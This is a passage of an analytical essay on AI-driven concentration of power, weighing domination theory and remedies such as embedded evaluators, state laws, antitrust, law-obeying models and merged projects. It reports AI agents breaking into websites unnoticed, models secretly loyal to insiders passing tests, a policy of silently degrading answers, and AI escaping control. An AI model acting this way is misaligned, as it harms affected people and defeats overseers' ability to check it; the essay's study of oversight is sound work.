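The remaining restraint on a ruling few is their conscience. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Hadshar accepts that people support democracy for moral reasons as well as practical ones, and that an AI company's chief executive who took over the world might give everyone the vote. But she doesn't want to rely on moral beliefs, because they could change quickly once AI produces much of what people read. After a few generations, the rulers might wonder why they should listen to people who contribute nothing.

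Past dictatorships also had rivals. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union fell partly because other countries did visibly better. A ruler of the whole world would have no rivals, and Hadshar thinks AI might even be able to enforce agreements between several rulers permanently. She distrusts predictions about "for ever", though, and doesn't think she needs them, since ten years of such rule would be bad enough.

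The chance to share power more widely is therefore real but probably shrinks with time. Today's insiders still need engineers, investors, chip makers and governments, all of whom can demand something in return. An insider who intends to share power once the dangerous period is over would be making the kind of promise that the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's account had learned not to trust.

### Kind masters

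Hadshar describes how control by a kind few might look in the United States. Elections continue, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems run by large technology companies, so the candidates tend to approve of what those companies do. Nobody has a job. The candidate who offers the best handouts wins, and people are happy to go along because they are getting rich. A handful of people decide on foreign policy and investment, and influence what everyone else hears and believes.

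The philosopher Philip Pettit has a theory of what is wrong with this. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose master is so kind that he never gives an unwelcome order. If freedom means that nobody interferes with you, this slave is free. Pettit thinks this can't be right, because the master could interfere whenever he liked and the slave could do nothing about it. He calls this domination, being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if that power is used kindly or not at all.

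Domination affects people even when nobody interferes with them. A slave who depends on a master's good mood has to watch for changes in it, flatter him and avoid certain subjects, and both of them know who is the superior. Some interference doesn't dominate anyone. A tax collector takes your money, but he isn't your master if you and your fellow citizens control the tax law on equal terms. Pettit judges a power by whether the people subject to it can control it.

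Suppose the seven executives who write the insurer's rules are kind and competent. They have dropped the 30-day rule, they pay every valid claim, and their 1,000 reviewers correct more mistakes than ever. Customers are better off than they were when they elected some of the rule-writers. But four of the executives could vote to bring the rule back tomorrow, and a customer who needs expensive treatment might hesitate to criticise the company in public.

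Such a company would dominate its customers less if they could easily switch to another, but market power makes that difficult. How much it dominates them also depends on what it controls. People can live with a careless music app, but in the future Hadshar describes, the same few people would control everyone's income and much of their news. She says that living on handouts "at the whim of the state" is a lot less robust than being able to strike.

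Domination is also a reason to doubt that a human ruler is always better than an artificial one. One LessWrong commenter, frustrated with governments, proposed "Claude for President", an AI guardian with a fixed term of office, after which people could keep it, choose a different model or end the experiment. The fixed term matters more than Claude's good behaviour because it lets people get rid of the guardian. An AI or a founder that nobody could remove would dominate people, however well they behaved.

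Researchers who study gradual disempowerment have told Hadshar that the distinction between human and AI rulers is arbitrary. She more or less agrees, and uses the distinction mainly to keep her subject manageable. The difference might well be small for someone who has no say in either case.

### What if the results are good?

A woman whose cancer has just been cured by a dominant firm's AI might not object to a few people controlling it. Elected governments start foolish wars and neglect the sick, and if a few competent people with obedient AI would do better, she might reasonably prefer them. The philosopher Richard Arneson argues that nobody has a basic right to a share of political power and that the best system is whichever produces the best results.

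Another philosopher, Matthew Kramer, attacks Pettit's idea more directly. He imagines a gentle giant who is strong enough to rule his neighbours but hates the thought of it and goes to live alone. The neighbours seem as free as they would be without him, because he is so unlikely to bother them. On this view, a firm's power over its customers matters only to the extent that the firm is likely to misuse it.

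These objections have force, and a starving person would be right to take the kind master's food. But anyone who judges by results has to count them over a long time. Suppose a new group of leaders takes over every ten years, and each has a 90 percent chance of being decent. If people can remove bad leaders at the end of each decade, they will live under bad ones about a tenth of the time. If they can't, and bad leaders never give up power, the chance of avoiding bad leaders for a whole century is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. If Davidson is right that great power attracts ruthless people, 90 percent is too high.

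Kramer's giant is reassuring because his good character is a premise of the story, whereas customers of a real company have to guess at the character of its executives and their successors.

Judging control by its results also requires someone to assess them. In the future Hadshar describes, the decision-makers also influence what everyone believes, so a contented public would be weak evidence that they were deciding well. Well-meaning executives can also be wrong about what people want, and competence doesn't settle questions of value, such as those Rahwan raised about self-driving cars.

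Many people might accept the bargain anyway. Hadshar worries that shareholders will become so rich that they won't mind losing their own political rights or their children's. The children could not undo the bargain, which makes it different from most choices adults make for themselves.

Permanent rule by a kind firm would be far better than extinction, and nothing in Pettit's theory suggests otherwise. But the risk of extinction is a poor argument against giving outsiders a say in what such a firm does, because a firm that answered to outsiders would still have people in charge of its AI.

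## What could make a firm's oversight answer to outsiders?

Outsiders can influence how a firm oversees its AI only if they know what happens inside the firm and can act on what they learn. In 2026 their knowledge of firms grew more than their power to act on it.

### Inspectors inside the firm

Outside testers have usually examined a model just before its public release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and problems can start then. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open AI models, and Apollo traces that incident to a much earlier stage of development than the final tests. Some risks also lie in a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model it runs. A tester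 who sees only the finished model can't check those.

In February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, ran a pilot to see what closer access would reveal. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let it use their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). On 15 October Anthropic went further and brought six METR employees into its offices. They have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

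OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope. Transluce will spend six weeks on site studying whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

That is less than the employee-level access Altman pledged on 12 September. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this criticism in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but he welcomes the programme because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. Safety researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) were also disappointed.

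There is good evidence that outsiders notice things a company misses. In mid-2026, OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI had not noticed, and Transluce's researchers found the intrusions from outside, according to Görgen (2026) in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*.

### Who may redact or delay a report?

Until recently Anthropic could veto what its evaluators published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that when METR reviewed part of the company's August risk report, Anthropic had the right to block the review or redact any of it; it did neither. Under the October terms Anthropic has no veto, but it can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

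OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay. One reason for a delay is to let the company fix a problem before anyone can exploit it. OpenAI had listed this reason among its principles for assessors in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers give software companies time for the same reason. But leading AI companies now release new models every few months, so after a long delay the public could be reading about a model that has already been replaced.

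METR's November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows how much redaction matters. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private numbers.

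AP (2026) reported that METR had found Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding covered only tasks that people can specify clearly and grade. Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on these tasks about twice as fast as before, but a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

Readers cannot judge the findings of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) for themselves. According to the report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, a broader right than the one it described in October, and removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. METR was still able to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

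Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious argument if AI is already advancing too quickly. But it could justify removing almost anything a rival might find useful, and McCandlish is also one of the seven founders who control Anthropic's deciding share. An independent official who could read the full report and rule on each deletion would be a better judge.

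Anthropic compares its evaluators to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. In the United States, bank examiners' reports are usually confidential, so the public sees less of them than it saw of METR's. But examiners report to a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR reports to the public, which has no such power over Anthropic.

Hosting a few inspectors costs a large company almost nothing, so a firm doesn't need to be dominant to adopt this remedy. It gives outsiders knowledge and makes false public statements riskier. Its main weakness is that the company invites the inspectors, controls much of their access and can stop inviting them. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If the proposal led to a legal right of entry, inspectors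 would no longer depend on an invitation.

### Three state laws

Three American states have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to tell outsiders about their safety work. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties.

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
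| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

Attorneys general and state officials can enforce these laws, and rivals, journalists and employees can check whether companies follow them. The laws apply to every developer above a certain size, so no such developer can gain an advantage by dropping the required work. But they mostly require companies to publish and report, and let each company choose its own safeguards.

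Fines under the New York law reach $1 million for a first violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eleven minutes in the second quarter of 2026. A company is more likely to obey because a violation would embarrass it and give useful evidence to people suing it than because of the fine.

If a 72-hour reporting deadline had applied to OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal, the company would have had to report it by 15 August, 26 days before it emailed Australia. But California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers, so breaking into a statistics portal would probably not have qualified. Even if it had, OpenAI would have had to tell California, not Australia.

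SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has a similar gap. It covers models that help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape their developer's control. It does not clearly cover an executive who uses an obedient model to gain power over everyone else. Legislators worried mainly about companies losing control of AI rather than about what companies might do with it.

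The Illinois audits could become the strongest of these duties because developers will not be able to decline them. But if the auditors only check whether a company follows its own safety framework, a company can pass by writing an undemanding one.

Congress could also weaken all three laws. Anthropic had been circulating an AI bill in Congress that would override some state laws, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said the wording was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

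### A "morally binding" promise

On 29 September 2026, some 20 executives and investors signed a commitment with President Trump at the White House. The signers included Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Google's Sundar Pichai. The commitment encourages companies to put internal controls on model training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an outside auditor. Görgen reports that the signers called it "morally binding" and that it carries no penalties. House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned consequences for anyone who broke it but didn't specify them.

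The auditor reports to an independent committee, which Zuckerberg explained is each company's board of directors. No public authority receives the reports. At Meta, Zuckerberg can elect the whole board with his own votes, so an auditor who found that he had misused the company's AI would report it to people he had chosen. Anthropic's board would be a somewhat better audience, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of its members.

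The pledge has had some effect. Both Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned it when they announced their outside evaluators. It also covers companies that have no outside evaluation programme, and a director who receives a worrying audit will find it harder to claim ignorance later. But it mainly strengthens boards, which insiders already control. Companies will also find the pledge harder to keep when they are short of money or time, or when a rival is about to overtake them.

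Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by early 2027, and its tasks may include defining how companies should report incidents. Görgen points out that OpenAI had left the Medicare breach off the list of incidents it published alongside its own reporting protocol. The companies know more about these systems than any legislature does, which is a good reason to consult them but a much weaker reason to let them decide which of their mistakes count as incidents.

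### When cooperation looks like a cartel

Competing companies could also agree to slow down together, so that none would lose its lead by being careful. American law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who prove that such an agreement harmed them can recover three times their losses.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers will need to allege more than similar public statements, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint must contain facts suggesting an actual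 agreement. The Court reasoned that companies may behave alike for their own reasons.

An actual agreement would be harder to defend, even if its purpose was safety. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that Congress had decided in favour of competition, so competitors could not defend restricting it by saying that competition itself was harmful.

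The invented market shows why judges are suspicious. Suppose the competing firms agree to all keep human reviewers, and the price rises from 100 to 106 to pay for the review. Many customers might approve. But if the firms also secretly agree to charge 115, they collect another 9 that pays for no extra review. Customers see only the higher price and are told it is for safety.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety without breaking antitrust law. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust*. Companies would learn from such guidance what the government does not intend to prosecute, but customers could still sue,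 as the chatbot subscribers did.

If rival firms cooperated, each could have time for testing without needing to dominate the market. But an agreement among the five leading American companies would still leave the decision with the two dozen or so people who choose their boards. An antitrust waiver would give outsiders a say only if it came with conditions, such as publishing every agreement, letting a regulator reject it and making it expire after a year or two. A legislature could remove the need for a waiver by writing the testing period into law, because firms that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another.

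### AI that refuses its maker

Cotra proposes requiring companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that make it difficult for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them differently. If a founder told such a model to help him take over the government, it would refuse, as a soldier might.

Anthropic and OpenAI have already published rules with a similar aim. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the values Anthropic wants its model to have. It asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Helping a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of a few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument for it. Anthropic wants to preserve the many-hands check, so that if AI replaces the soldiers, officials and employees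 who might have refused an order, the AI can refuse too.

People often seek power in ordinary ways, such as running for office or building a better product, so Claude has to judge which uses of power are legitimate. Anthropic tells it to consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold the person to account, and whether the action is open or depends on secrecy.

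Anthropic wants people to be able to correct Claude, and the company's official decision-making has the final say on oversight. Claude may object to an order and decline to help, but it should not lie, sabotage work, or resist retraining or shutdown. If Claude refused an order from Anthropic's founders, they could therefore train a model that would obey. This would be harder if Claude could resist retraining, but so would fixing a model whose values had turned out badly. Nobody can yet verify a model's values well enough to know whether they need fixing.

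In the autumn 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, which sets out the rules for its models, OpenAI commits to keeping humanity in control of how people use AI and how they shape its behaviour. OpenAI says it will not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance, persecution or eroding participation in civic life. It also tells the models not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own. OpenAI can revise these commitments, and its top-level rules outrank the instructions of developers and users.

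Cotra's proposal would give the law the role that these documents give the company, with the advantage that voters have some influence over the law. But obeying the law is not always enough. In the Forethought scenario, an AI system that follows any legal instruction makes the next generation of AI obey one executive, because no law forbids it. Anthropic raised a related problem when it argued to the Department of War that existing surveillance law had not anticipated AI. An AI that enforced the law perfectly could also strengthen a government that had passed bad laws.

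Customers and governments have reason to prefer a model that won't secretly serve its maker, so a competitive market might reward this remedy if buyers could tell which models were secretly loyal. They can't tell by chatting with a model, and a secretly loyal one would try to pass simple tests. Hadshar thinks it seems quite feasible to audit a model's alignment and to improve security inside companies so that individuals can't tamper with its training. Cotra's remedy therefore also needs the inspectors, who would have to look for what insiders had done to the AI as well as what it might do by itself.

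### Selling what the firm uses itself

Cotra also proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it. This rule would matter most when one firm is far ahead, because that firm could no longer keep its best AI to itself. Rivals could use the AI to catch up, governments could use it to defend themselves, and newspapers could use it to investigate the firm.

The rule could also make the firm less careful. Suppose a company uses a new model internally for three months while its staff test it. Under the rule, it would have to sell the model on the first day of internal use or stop using it until the tests were done. A company in a hurry would sell the model before the tests were done. The rule would also have to cover the price, because a firm could offer its best model for a billion dollars a month and truthfully call it available.

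The strongest objection is that some models are very good at finding weaknesses in software, and a company that sold them to everybody would sell them to criminals too. Anthropic dealt with this in November by releasing one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and anybody can buy it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which have to apply, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Cotra's rule might allow this if selling the safeguarded version counts as selling the model. If it doesn't, the rule would require Anthropic to sell a powerful hacking tool to anybody.

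Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to letting companies make this choice. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), he accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but fears that a few companies will decide, in the name of safety, who may do advanced research and on what. He cites an Anthropic policy that could silently make some answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it, but Konwinski complains that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

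He also thinks secrecy is bad for safety, because medicine and aviation became safer when many people could look for mistakes. That is true, but publishing an unfixed flaw in software that millions of people use can help someone build a weapon, which is rarely the case with a flaw in an aircraft.

In August, Sam Altman gave a similar warning, telling the podcaster David Senra that he worried about a few companies or people controlling AI. He said fear of AI escaping human control could help bring this about, because frightened people might "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered...*, takes this as a veiled reference to Amodei. The warning would be more convincing from somebody else, since OpenAI's own most powerful models are closed. But it describes a real danger in the shelter argument, because a firm that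 says only it can be trusted with the strongest AI is asking for both market power and authority over everyone else.

A company could give the unrestricted model to several governments, university laboratories and independent testers, and sell the safeguarded one to everybody else. An outside body could decide who qualified, and applicants could appeal. Outsiders would then have allies who could use the best AI, without every criminal having it too. The main weakness is that whoever ran the list would have a great deal of power, and governments would want to control the list.

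### Utility prices, public rivals and elected directors

Narechania and Sitaraman, who think AI may become a natural monopoly, want the government to consider remedies it has used for railways and electricity. The government could regulate AI companies' prices and products, fund competitors, build a public option, or impose democratic governance. Goldstein and Salib reply that even if AI is a natural monopoly, the best response might be to do nothing for now.

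Price regulation suits the sheltered firm well. Suppose a regulator let it charge its costs plus 10 a unit. It would charge 116 with human review and 110 without, and earn 10 a unit either way, so its managers would no longer gain 6 a unit by dismissing the reviewers. Customers would pay 116 with review, down from 130. The regulator could also decide what kind of review counted as a necessary cost, which would bring oversight partly under public control. This remedy needs a dominant firm, because competition already holds down other firms' prices.

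Goldstein and Salib object that regulators would have to guess which AI is worth building. Even leading experts disagree about that, and Goldstein and Salib think the only way to find out is to let many companies make big bets, most of which will fail. They rely on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, in which innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to push them but not so much that they can't profit from a new idea. Goldstein and Salib think today's AI market may be close to that point, because a few leaders earn high profits for a short time before followers catch up.

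This is a good argument about prices and innovation, but it doesn't address concerns about control. In their own 2045 scenario, four companies have profit margins of only about 1 percent and are still immensely powerful. Faster innovation might also be a drawback for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly for human overseers to keep up.

A public option would give people an AI service that answered to elected officials, and a customer who disliked a dominant firm's rules could switch to it. Goldstein and Salib doubt that it would succeed, because private investors have already invested heavily in AI and every company is competing for the same scarce engineers. But they also argue that a follower can train a model nearly as good as the best for a small fraction of the cost. If so, a government could afford one without matching the leaders' spending. Konwinski similarly proposes a research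 commons with public and philanthropic money, where scientists from many institutions could work with advanced models. He concedes that its budget would not match the largest private ones.

Both versions would be months behind the leading firms' AI, which is fine for most purposes but might not be if one firm's AI began to improve itself quickly. A public AI would also give more power to the officials who ran it. A government could use it to watch people, so it would need as much outside inspection as a private one.

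Democratic governance most directly addresses who decides. For example, users or workers could elect some of a company's directors. Germany already requires its largest companies to give employees half the seats on their supervisory boards, although the shareholders' side can usually break a tie.

On a seven-seat board like Anthropic's, where the trust chooses four directors and the founders three, the trust's directors can win any vote if they stay together. If a law gave two seats to directors elected by users, and the trust and the founders each gave up one, the trust would have three seats, the founders two and the users two. Any two groups could then outvote the third, so all three would have equal voting power (a Banzhaf index of 0.5 each) despite the trust's extra seat, provided the groups voted as blocs and did not always agree.

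Goldstein and Salib say little about electing directors, which they group with measures meant to increase competition. Electing directors does not increase competition, but it changes how a firm with spare resources uses them. If elected directors wanted expensive review, a dominant firm could afford it, while a firm facing strong competition might lose its customers unless its rivals had elected directors too.

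The elections are the weak point, because hundreds of millions of people in many countries use the leading models and most would not vote for directors they had never heard of. A small, organised group could win the seats, or the company could campaign for friendly candidates through a product that voters use every day. It might work better to choose a few hundred users by lot, pay them to study the company and let them pick the directors.

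### One project or several?

A government that trusted none of these remedies could merge the leading AI projects into one. The merged project would have no domestic rivals, so it could spend more time on testing. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a partial merger gives OpenBrain time to be careful and leaves a small committee in charge of the result.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging Western efforts to build AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. Merging would end the race between Western companies but might speed up the race with China, whose government could find a single state-backed project more threatening. A single project could concentrate the best security staff, but it might also attract stronger attacks. Forethought found the overall effect on the race with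 China and on security hard to predict. It was more confident that merging would concentrate power, because rival projects can check one another, and customers and governments can switch between them. It tentatively concluded that merging would be a bad idea.

An example with invented numbers illustrates what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a merged project has a 2 percent chance of losing control of its AI, because it tests carefully, and a 15 percent chance that its leaders will use the AI to seize power. Three rivals in a race each have a 5 percent chance of losing control. Each one's leaders have only a 2 percent chance of seizing power, because the other two rivals would probably stop them. Now suppose a law forces all three to test for longer, which cuts each one's chance of losing control to 3 percent.

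| Arrangement | Some AI escapes control | Some leaders seize power | At least one of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| One merged project | 2.0% | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Three rivals in a race | 14.3% | 5.9% | 19.3% |
| Three rivals under a testing law | 8.7% | 5.9% | 14.1% |

With these numbers, a merger beats an unregulated race, but rivals under a common law beat both. Different numbers would change the order. The merger looks better if a hurried company is very likely to lose control of its AI, and several projects look better if rivals would quickly notice and stop a plot. The table treats the risks as independent, although rivals that copy one another's training methods might all make the same mistake.

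A testing law would depend on inspectors with a right to enter companies and check whether they had obeyed it. It would also have to apply abroad, or at least to the companies close behind. Without an agreement with China, the law could slow the American companies until a Chinese one caught up. Cotra accepts that keeping several companies level leaves less slack for safety and would be hard to arrange precisely.

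Regardless of the numbers, a government that starts with several projects can still merge them later if the race becomes too dangerous. Splitting up a merged project would be much harder, because by then its leaders might control the strongest AI in the country and have little reason to give it up.
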